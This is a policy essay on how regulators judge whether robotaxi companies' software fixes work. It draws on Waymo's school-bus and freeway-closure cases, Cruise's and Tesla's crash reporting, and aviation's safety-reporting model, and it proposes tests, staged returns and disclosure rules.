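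NHTSA had two further concerns about the Tesla remedy. Owners had to opt in to part of it, and drivers could easily reverse that part. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address related problems but weren't in the recall. Such updates make a remedy hard to judge, because by the time there have been enough crashes to assess it, the cars no longer run the software the company called the fix. NHTSA's query was still open in late 2025, a year and a half after it began.

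The Autopilot case is an imperfect guide to robotaxis because its remedy had to change how drivers behave. In the Waymo query, NHTSA can focus on the company's software and staff.

Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes the defect in the Waymo query by the car's behaviour, as passing a school bus after initially slowing or stopping. The Austin car of January 2026 stopped for the bus and then passed it, so it fits that description whatever the cause. Waymo could still argue that the defect was in the software's priorities, which the hotfix corrected, and that a remote assistant's wrong answer is a different problem. Defining defects by behaviour seems better for safety, because a company then can't call a remedy adequate while the dangerous behaviour continues.

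The recall query's great weakness is timing, because it can't begin until failures have repeated on the road. Around school buses, those failures are the events we want to prevent. NHTSA opened the Waymo query almost a year and more than 100 million miles after the company finished installing the hotfix, although the agency already had an investigation open.

### Restricting a permit until the fix works

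A regulator can restrict a permit without knowing what went wrong, which reduces exposure while the company looks for the cause. The California DMV can limit the number of cars, the roads, the weather or the hours, or require a test driver on board. If it finds an imminent hazard, the restriction takes effect immediately. The company can request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

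The November freeway restriction covers both Waymo's commercial permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). If it had covered only the commercial permit, Waymo might have kept sending empty cars past the same roadworks as a test. Waymo can still test there with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). That seems a good arrangement, because Waymo can gather evidence while someone is ready to intervene.

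Before freeway rides resume, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other difficult conditions. The department hasn't given a timetable, according to Potter. Under the rules, the company submits data on how it has addressed the deficiencies, and the department must lift the restriction once satisfied. The rules don't specify how much data is enough or whether the tests must include new layouts.

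Suppose Waymo's cars passed 100 freeway closures a day in the autumn. Eight entries in 37 days would be about one per 460 closures. By the clean-run rule, Waymo would need almost 1,400 closures in a row without an entry to show, at 95% confidence, just that the new version is better than the old one. A few dozen successful supervised drives would therefore be very weak evidence of improvement.

California also gives the department an even stronger power, to immediately suspend any car subject to an open federal recall of its automated driving system. Waymo's November recall over closed lanes covered nearly its whole fleet, and the remedy wasn't ready. Read literally, the rule would let the department take nearly all of Waymo's California cars off the road.

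A company can reduce this risk by installing a fix before it files the recall, so the rule rewards speed. Fast fixes are good if they work, but the company gets the same benefit from a narrow fix as from a broad one.

### Proposals for testing fixes

Several changes could make these regimes better at detecting case fixes, but they all take time. The main objection is that delaying a system that is safer than human drivers may lead to more deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report by Kalra and Groves, found that releasing cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers usually saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

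Waymo's cars have had about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than the human benchmark. At that rate, taking the whole fleet off the road for a week would lead to roughly 12 more injury crashes if average human drivers drove those miles instead. Roughly one of them would involve a serious injury or death. This is a strong argument against grounding a fleet over every recurring fault.

The overall average is a much weaker argument against limits on driving in one situation, because we can't use it to judge how Waymo's cars do around stopped school buses or on freeways.

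Delaying a fix for extra tests leaves the faulty version on the road. At the rate before the hotfix, a two-week delay would have led to about three more school-bus citations. But the company can install a promising fix at once and keep the cars out of the dangerous situation until the tests are complete, so that the tests delay only the return to full service.

#### Independent tests with unseen variants

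An outside team could test for a class fix by using its own versions of the situation in which the software failed. Of the four proposals, only this one can detect a case fix before the cars encounter that situation again.

It also needs few tests, because a case fix tends to fail often on new variants. Software that still fails on one new layout in five has only about a 1% chance of handling 20 of them in a row. Proving that failures are very rare would take far more tests.

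Preparing the scenes is the expensive part, because someone has to write them for each serious fault, convert them for each company's simulator and sensors, and replace them before the next correction. A company may also be reluctant to give its software to outsiders, though it could run the scenes itself while an assessor watches.

The most serious objection is that errors in the simulator would carry over into the tests. The assessor should therefore repeat some of the layouts on a track, and check that the old version fails in simulation where it failed on the road. Outsiders might also write unreasonably hard scenes, but comparing the old and new versions on the same scenes largely solves this problem.

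I would expect this proposal to give the most safety for its cost.

#### A failure rate declared in advance

Before releasing a fix, the company could state how often it expects the failure to recur, how it will count recurrences, and what result would show that the fix has failed. If the failure then recurred, the company could not reclassify it as a different kind of failure.

Suppose Waymo had promised that its hotfix would cut school-bus citations tenfold, from 12 in 51 days. If the hotfix met that target, Waymo would expect about 1.2 citations in the next 51 days at the same exposure, and the chance of four or more would be only about 3%. Waymo could have declared that four citations would mean the hotfix had missed its target.

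Austin alone had at least four violations after the update. If police had cited all four within that period, the rule would have triggered an alarm by early January 2026, ten months before the recall query.

The company would have to count encounters as well as failures, which takes work but should be possible because its cars have many cameras. It would also have to state in writing how many failures it would accept. Few executives would want to sign a document that allows one illegal school-bus pass a month, since a lawyer could read it to a jury after a crash. Companies might instead set targets so loose that they always meet them.

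A regulator could prevent that by approving the target, and perhaps by giving honest estimates some legal protection. The proposal works badly for rare and deadly failures, because nobody should wait for four events. The target for those failures would have to cover a more common warning sign, such as a car starting to move while a school bus's stop arm is out.

#### A staged return to service

After a restriction, the company could return a few cars to the road first and add more as it gathers evidence from them. California already seems to have the powers this requires, since the department can limit the fleet by area and road type.

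The hypothetical fleet passes 100 freeway closures a day when all its cars are running. If 10% of the cars return for two weeks and 30% for the next two, they will pass 560 closures in total. If the fix is no better than the autumn software, there is about a 70% chance that at least one car will enter a closed lane during those four weeks. The average would be 1.2 entries, compared with about six if the entire fleet had returned at once.

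If the four weeks pass without an entry, the full fleet needs about eight more days to reach the 1,400 closures. The whole process takes about five weeks, compared with two for an immediate full return, but it exposes road workers to fewer failures while the fix is unproven.

A company could make the stages too easy by starting on quiet roads or avoiding the hours when crews close lanes. The stages should therefore depend on the number and variety of closures passed, as well as the time elapsed.

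#### Automatic limits after a recurrence

The permit could state in advance that if a supposedly fixed failure recurs, the company must stop operating its cars in that type of situation within a day. Neither the company nor the regulator would then have to decide under pressure. Such an automatic limit could have prevented most of the autumn entries into closed freeway lanes.

Choosing the trigger is difficult because even an excellent fix will occasionally fail in a large fleet. At the rate before the hotfix, Waymo would have received about 58 school-bus citations in a 180-day school year. A fix that prevented 99% of them would still leave an average of 0.6 per school year.

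| Trigger in one school year | Chance that a 99% effective fix sets it off |
|---|---|
| One citation | 44% |
| Two citations | 12% |
| Three citations | 2% |

A limit after one citation would therefore penalize a very good fix almost half the time. A limit after three would rarely do so and would still catch a poor fix quickly. If the fix prevented only half of the violations, the third citation would come after about 18 school days on average. These numbers would need to be adjusted as the fleet grows, preferably by counting citations per encounter.

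The drawbacks of a limit depend on how narrow it is. Keeping robotaxis off the streets for four hours on each school day would remove about 8% of the hours in a year, though probably a larger share of the rides. Some passengers would switch to human drivers, who are more dangerous on average. This seems acceptable for a few weeks while the company finds the cause, but less acceptable if the limit continues because nobody has decided what would end it.

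Automatic limits also give companies a reason to miss recurrences or to sort them into a new category. So the trigger for a limit would need to be defined by the car's behaviour and based on events that someone outside the company can count. School-bus cameras in Austin provide such a count, but most closed freeway lanes have nothing similar.

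## What companies disclose and what outsiders need

Few outsiders have a count of their own like the one from Austin's bus cameras, so they mostly depend on what companies and regulators publish. To judge whether a fix worked, they need:

- the failure events
- exposure, preferably counted in encounters
- the software version involved in each event
- a definition of the failure that stays the same
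- the date of each change to the software or to where the cars may drive
- the part that remote staff played

A hypothetical record of school-bus violations shows why a count of events isn't enough.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses met | 300 | 1,200 |
| Illegal passes | 12 | 12 |
| Passes after a wrong answer from remote staff | 0 | 9 |

After the software fix, the cars made as many illegal passes as before but met four times as many buses, so the rate of illegal passes fell from 4% to 1%. Someone who saw only the count would think the fix had done nothing. Excluding passes caused by the remote staff's mistakes, the rate fell from 4% to 0.25%. The fix mostly worked, and the company should now look at its remote staff, or at why the new version relies on them so much.

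### What is public now

No public source in the United States supplies all of this.

| What outsiders need | Federal crash reports | California reports | Recall filings | Companies' own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure events | Crashes only | Collisions and some other events | Some incidents | Crashes (Waymo) |
| Exposure | No | Miles | Number of vehicles | Miles (Waymo) |
| Software version | A label, which may be confidential | If the state demands it | Often, for the faulty software | No |
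| Stable definition | Yes, for crashes | Yes, for listed events | The company writes one per recall | The company chooses |
| Dates of changes | No | No | Yes, for that fix | Rarely |
| Role of remote staff | Sometimes | No routine public count | Sometimes | Occasional examples |

Companies file the federal reports under an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies if the ADS was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash. The company has five days to report the crash if someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag went off, or a vehicle needed towing. Reports on most lesser crashes are due the following month, but the company can leave out a crash that probably did less than $1,000 of damage, unless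 the robotaxi hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

The order covers only crashes. Waymo didn't have to report its illegal school-bus passes or its autumn entries into closed freeway lanes, because none led to a collision. The $1,000 threshold, new in 2025, excluded many minor crashes from reporting in which another driver hit a stationary robotaxi, so a fall in reports after June 2025 is poor evidence of safer driving.

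NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* doesn't require companies to report their fleet size or mileage. The agency publishes the month of each crash but not the day. Waymo installed its school-bus hotfix between November 5 and 17, 2025, so outsiders can't tell from the month whether a crash that November happened before or after the hotfix. The software version could tell them, but a company may enter only a trade name, which could cover many releases.

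Several commenters asked NHTSA to add mileage, near misses or independent checks of the reports, but the agency declined in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It regards the order as an early warning of defects, not as a basis for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and it can request mileage when it investigates. It also wants to limit paperwork, which it estimates at 19,208 hours a year for the whole industry. If each of the 67 companies that it expects to report ADS crashes spent two hours a month on a mileage report, the total would rise by about 1,600 hours, or 8%. That seems like little extra work for data that would turn crash counts into rates.

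NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, and it could reconsider then. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in January 2026 would make companies report mileage and unplanned stops (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

California collects more data than the federal government. Companies must report every collision within ten days, and the state's DMV posts the reports online. Its April 2026 rules replace the old disengagement counts with reports on system failures, stalled cars, hard braking and miles driven. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must forward it to the DMV. These notices are especially useful because someone outside the company decides what counts as a violation. But the mileage reports don't include how many school buses or lane closures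 the cars met.

Recall filings are the best public source for dates. The June 2026 filing on construction zones shows that Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on June 1, a week before it decided on the recall (NHTSA, 2026). But the filings contain little about exposure, and they can arrive late. On November 24, 2025, a week after Waymo finished installing the school-bus hotfix, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it had developed a fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Topka may have known about the fix and wanted a written answer, but it seems more likely that even the regulator didn't have the date.

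Companies also choose their own definitions when they publish voluntarily. According to the senator's office, Tesla's safety figures for its driver assistance count a crash only if the system was on within five seconds of the crash. A crash eight seconds after the driver takes over would fall within the federal window but be left out of Tesla's figures.

### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

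Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the crash but not the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that Cruise employees had tried to show regulators the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but hadn't mentioned the dragging. The California DMV said it saw only the video up to the car's first stop and learned of the rest from another agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and testing on October 24. Cruise never carried driverless passengers in the state again, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

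Cruise also paid a $1.5 million federal penalty in 2024 over its incomplete reports, and later a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false one. NHTSA's settlement required the company to report its fleet size, mileage and relevant software updates. Regulators can evidently collect most of the missing data, although NHTSA did so here only after Cruise had misled it.

Cruise reported the collision, which another driver had started. The new failure mode was that the car pulled over with a person under it, and only a full description of the event, not a count of crashes, could have revealed that.

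### What Tesla redacted

NHTSA lets companies request confidentiality for three fields in a crash report: the software version, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the narrative. The agency withholds the information unless its chief counsel rejects the request, so a redaction doesn't mean that anyone at NHTSA has agreed the contents are confidential.

For about a year, Tesla was the only ADS operator to redact every crash narrative in full, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Tesla said it was protecting confidential business information (Engadget, *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*). Citing that legal category doesn't explain what a competitor could learn from a description of a car hitting a fence.

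In May 2026 Tesla released all 17 of its robotaxi crash narratives. Electrek judged that most of the crashes weren't the system's fault. In two of them, a remote employee had taken over driving from the software. One drove the car up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour in July 2025, and another drove into a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour in January 2026. Electrek (2026) found that Tesla listed the driver as remote in a report's data field for the first time after a later crash in Houston.

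Without the narratives, an outsider would probably have blamed the software for those two crashes. The redactions hid facts that favoured Tesla's software and others that raised doubts about the company's remote driving. It's still unclear how serious those doubts should be because the number of remote drives is unknown, and three crashes in 100 drives would be much more alarming than three in 100,000.

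The change has lasted, at least in part, for robotaxis. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report on a September crash in Dallas, including its public narrative. According to the narrative, the car hit a pothole near a work zone at about 29 miles per hour, and a rider said they had sought medical care. Electrek describes only the release of narratives, so the software versions may still be hidden.

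Tesla has not made the same change for driver assistance, which produces far more of its reports. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla still redacted all three fields on virtually all of these reports in September. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives. Tesla has reported nearly 4,000 driver-assistance crashes and accounts for about 85% of the industry's driver-assistance reports. Lambert reasonably doesn't treat that share as proof that Tesla's software is worse, since its systems probably drive more miles than anyone else's.

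Tesla also kept its answers about the Cybercab private. NHTSA sent it 21 questions about how it certified the car, and the public version of the reply contains no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

### Confidential counts in the school-bus query

NHTSA's summary of the Waymo recall query has a table of incident counts by source, but the manufacturer's count and the total are marked confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's reading of the full summary. The public learns only that there were "a large number" of incidents and that "a majority" occurred after the hotfix.

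NHTSA does publish these numbers in other cases. When it opened its investigation into the Waymo that hit a child in January 2026, it listed one incident and none from the manufacturer. In October, after a petition about Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones, it listed four, with none from the manufacturer. The agency probably withholds counts that a company supplied in confidence. It would then have to withhold the total too, because anyone could subtract the eight citations listed under "other" from it and get close to Waymo's number.

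Outsiders need the missing total to tell whether the hotfix helped. If the list includes the 12 citations from before the hotfix was complete, later incidents would be "a majority" whether there were 13 or 30 of them by the end of March. With 13, the daily rate would have fallen by more than half, while with 30 it would hardly have changed.

The other public number is the 19 violations in Austin that news reports cited in November 2026. Topka's email shows that the school district had already documented 19 a year earlier, so the number almost certainly excludes later violations, which are the ones the query is about.

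### The Senate inquiry into remote staff

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their remote assistance. His office made the inquiry on its own, without a committee's power to demand answers. It published the results on March 31 in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential business information, while Tesla did not address the question in its reply, according to TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage*.

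The companies were more open about staffing and delays. About half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas, where they need a local driving licence but not a US one. The average one-way delay between car and assistant is 250 milliseconds for Waymo's overseas staff and 150 milliseconds for its US staff. May Mobility gave a worst-case delay of 500 milliseconds, and Tesla and Aurora gave no figures. Tesla said its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

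The senator's office emphasizes these delays, which seems right for remote driving, since a car going 10 miles per hour travels more than four feet in 300 milliseconds. But an extra tenth of a second matters little when an assistant has to say whether a stopped bus has its lights on. The assistant who got that question wrong in Austin was in Michigan, according to the NTSB, so overseas staffing didn't cause the mistake.

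It would be more useful to know how often the assistants give wrong answers. If a fleet's assistants get 99.9% of answers right, they make ten mistakes a day when they answer 10,000 questions a day, but one every ten days when they answer 100 a day. The companies withheld the number of questions, so we can't tell which case is closer to theirs.

All seven also said that their cars would reject dangerous advice. The Austin car followed such advice, but it had requested help because its software was uncertain, and a car in that position has little basis for rejecting the answer.

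### The argument for publishing every version's record

The case for requiring companies to publish events and exposure for every software version can be set out like this:

1. Whether a fix worked depends on the failure rates before and after it.
2. Nobody can calculate those rates without events and exposure for each version.
3. The company shouldn't be the only judge of its own fixes.
4. Regulators can't do all of the checking in private.
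5. Publication would do less harm than the failures it would help to prevent.

The first premise is close to a definition. The rate on the road is what matters in the end, though tests on new variants can show earlier that a fix is too narrow.

Injury crashes are too rare for one software version's count to reveal any problem short of a disaster. Outsiders could learn much more from the number of illegal passes per school bus encountered, or entries into closed lanes per closure encountered, so the choice of events matters more than the number of versions. A company could also group minor releases together, as long as it chose the groups in advance.

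Cruise is the obvious support for the third premise, but the premise doesn't require bad faith. Waymo validated its school-bus hotfix and filed a recall, but its cars kept passing school buses.

The fourth premise matters most. NHTSA can demand everything on the list, and in December 2025 it asked Waymo for much of it. Publication would add little if the agency always acted quickly on such data, but it learned of the Atlanta school-bus incident from the media, and a school district documented the violations in Austin. People outside the agency also have decisions to make. The district had to decide whether to ask Waymo to stay off the roads while students were travelling, and it could not calculate a rate itself.

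### Objections

#### Trade secrets

Some of this information has commercial value. The number of remote requests per mile would help a rival estimate Waymo's labour costs, and mileage by neighbourhood could show where demand is strong.

But outsiders don't need either of those to judge a fix. A company could publish the share of remote answers that were wrong without giving the number of requests per mile. It could report encounters by city instead of by street, after a three-month delay, and label its software versions A, B and C. A competitor would probably gain little from learning that version B illegally passed 12 of 1,200 buses. Waymo already publishes its mileage, and most large carmakers make their crash narratives public, apparently without much harm.

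#### Misleading comparisons

People already compare companies by their raw counts, which make the company with the most miles look the worst. Publishing exposure data, such as miles driven, would improve those comparisons, though they could still be unfair because, as NHTSA points out, companies drive in different places.

Comparing a company's new version with its old one avoids much of this problem, because the cities and the cars are mostly the same, but repeated comparisons produce false alarms. If a company releases 12 equally safe versions a year and outsiders test each one at 95% confidence, there is a 46% chance that at least one will look worse by luck alone. Regulators should therefore investigate a bad result before imposing restrictions.

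#### Weaker incentives to look for faults

The most serious objection to publishing violation counts seems to be that they make companies with better monitoring look worse. Suppose two companies each make 100 illegal passes, but one detects 90 of them and the other detects 30. If both publish what they find, the company with better monitoring will appear to have made three times as many. NHTSA warns of a similar bias in its crash data, because carmakers whose vehicles transmit more information learn of more crashes.

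An auditor could estimate how many violations a company misses by checking recordings. Suppose the auditor picked 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses at random and found 40 illegal passes, of which the company had recorded only 20. The auditor could then estimate that the company's monitoring misses about half of illegal passes, and the regulator could correct the published rate and penalise the company for poor monitoring. Counts from bus cameras and police notices would also help, since a company can't lower them by monitoring its cars less carefully.

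Even so, companies would have some reason to avoid investigating borderline cases. This is a good argument for keeping near misses and internal test failures out of the public record, but a weak one for hiding violations that happened on public roads.

#### Privacy

Crash reports can identify injured people, and video from a robotaxi shows passers-by who never agreed to appear in it. NHTSA removes personal information and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number. This protection is limited, because Lambert matched many of Tesla's redacted reports to specific fatal crashes using the city, the vehicle and the time, even though the hidden narratives kept the cause secret.

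A table of events and encounters by software version contains no names. It would also remove most of the need to publish exact dates, since the version label shows whether an event came before or after the fix. Companies could show the regulator video when it needed to see it, without releasing the video to the public.

### How aviation divides the information

Aviation is the usual model for learning from mistakes without punishing the people who report them. In the United States, pilots, controllers and mechanics can report their own errors to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976, so the reports don't go directly to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports in a database. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose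 a penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Under a separate arrangement, airlines check recordings of routine flights for warning signs, such as an approach that was too fast, and share trends with the FAA without identifying the crew. The agency generally can't use these data for punishment, and the public doesn't see them.

Aviation keeps near-miss reports confidential, which robotaxi companies might like, but it also makes a lot public. The NTSB publishes its findings on accidents, including transcripts of cockpit recordings, though not the audio. The government publishes the number of flights by airline and aircraft type, which gives outsiders the exposure. When the FAA orders a repair to an unsafe design, it publishes the order, with the models affected and the deadline. If robotaxi companies kept near misses confidential and also withheld their exposure, they would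 be adopting aviation's protections for companies without the public disclosure that accompanies them.

The reasons for confidentiality are also weaker for robotaxis than for pilots. A pilot who misheard an instruction may be the only person who knows, and might not report it without confidentiality. A robotaxi records its mistakes, so the company can find them without anyone reporting them.

Remote assistants are more like pilots, because they may be the first to know that they made a mistake and have an obvious reason to keep quiet about it. For example, an assistant may realise a minute after answering that the bus's lights were flashing. A protected channel outside the company would suit these reports, and it could also accept reports from test drivers.
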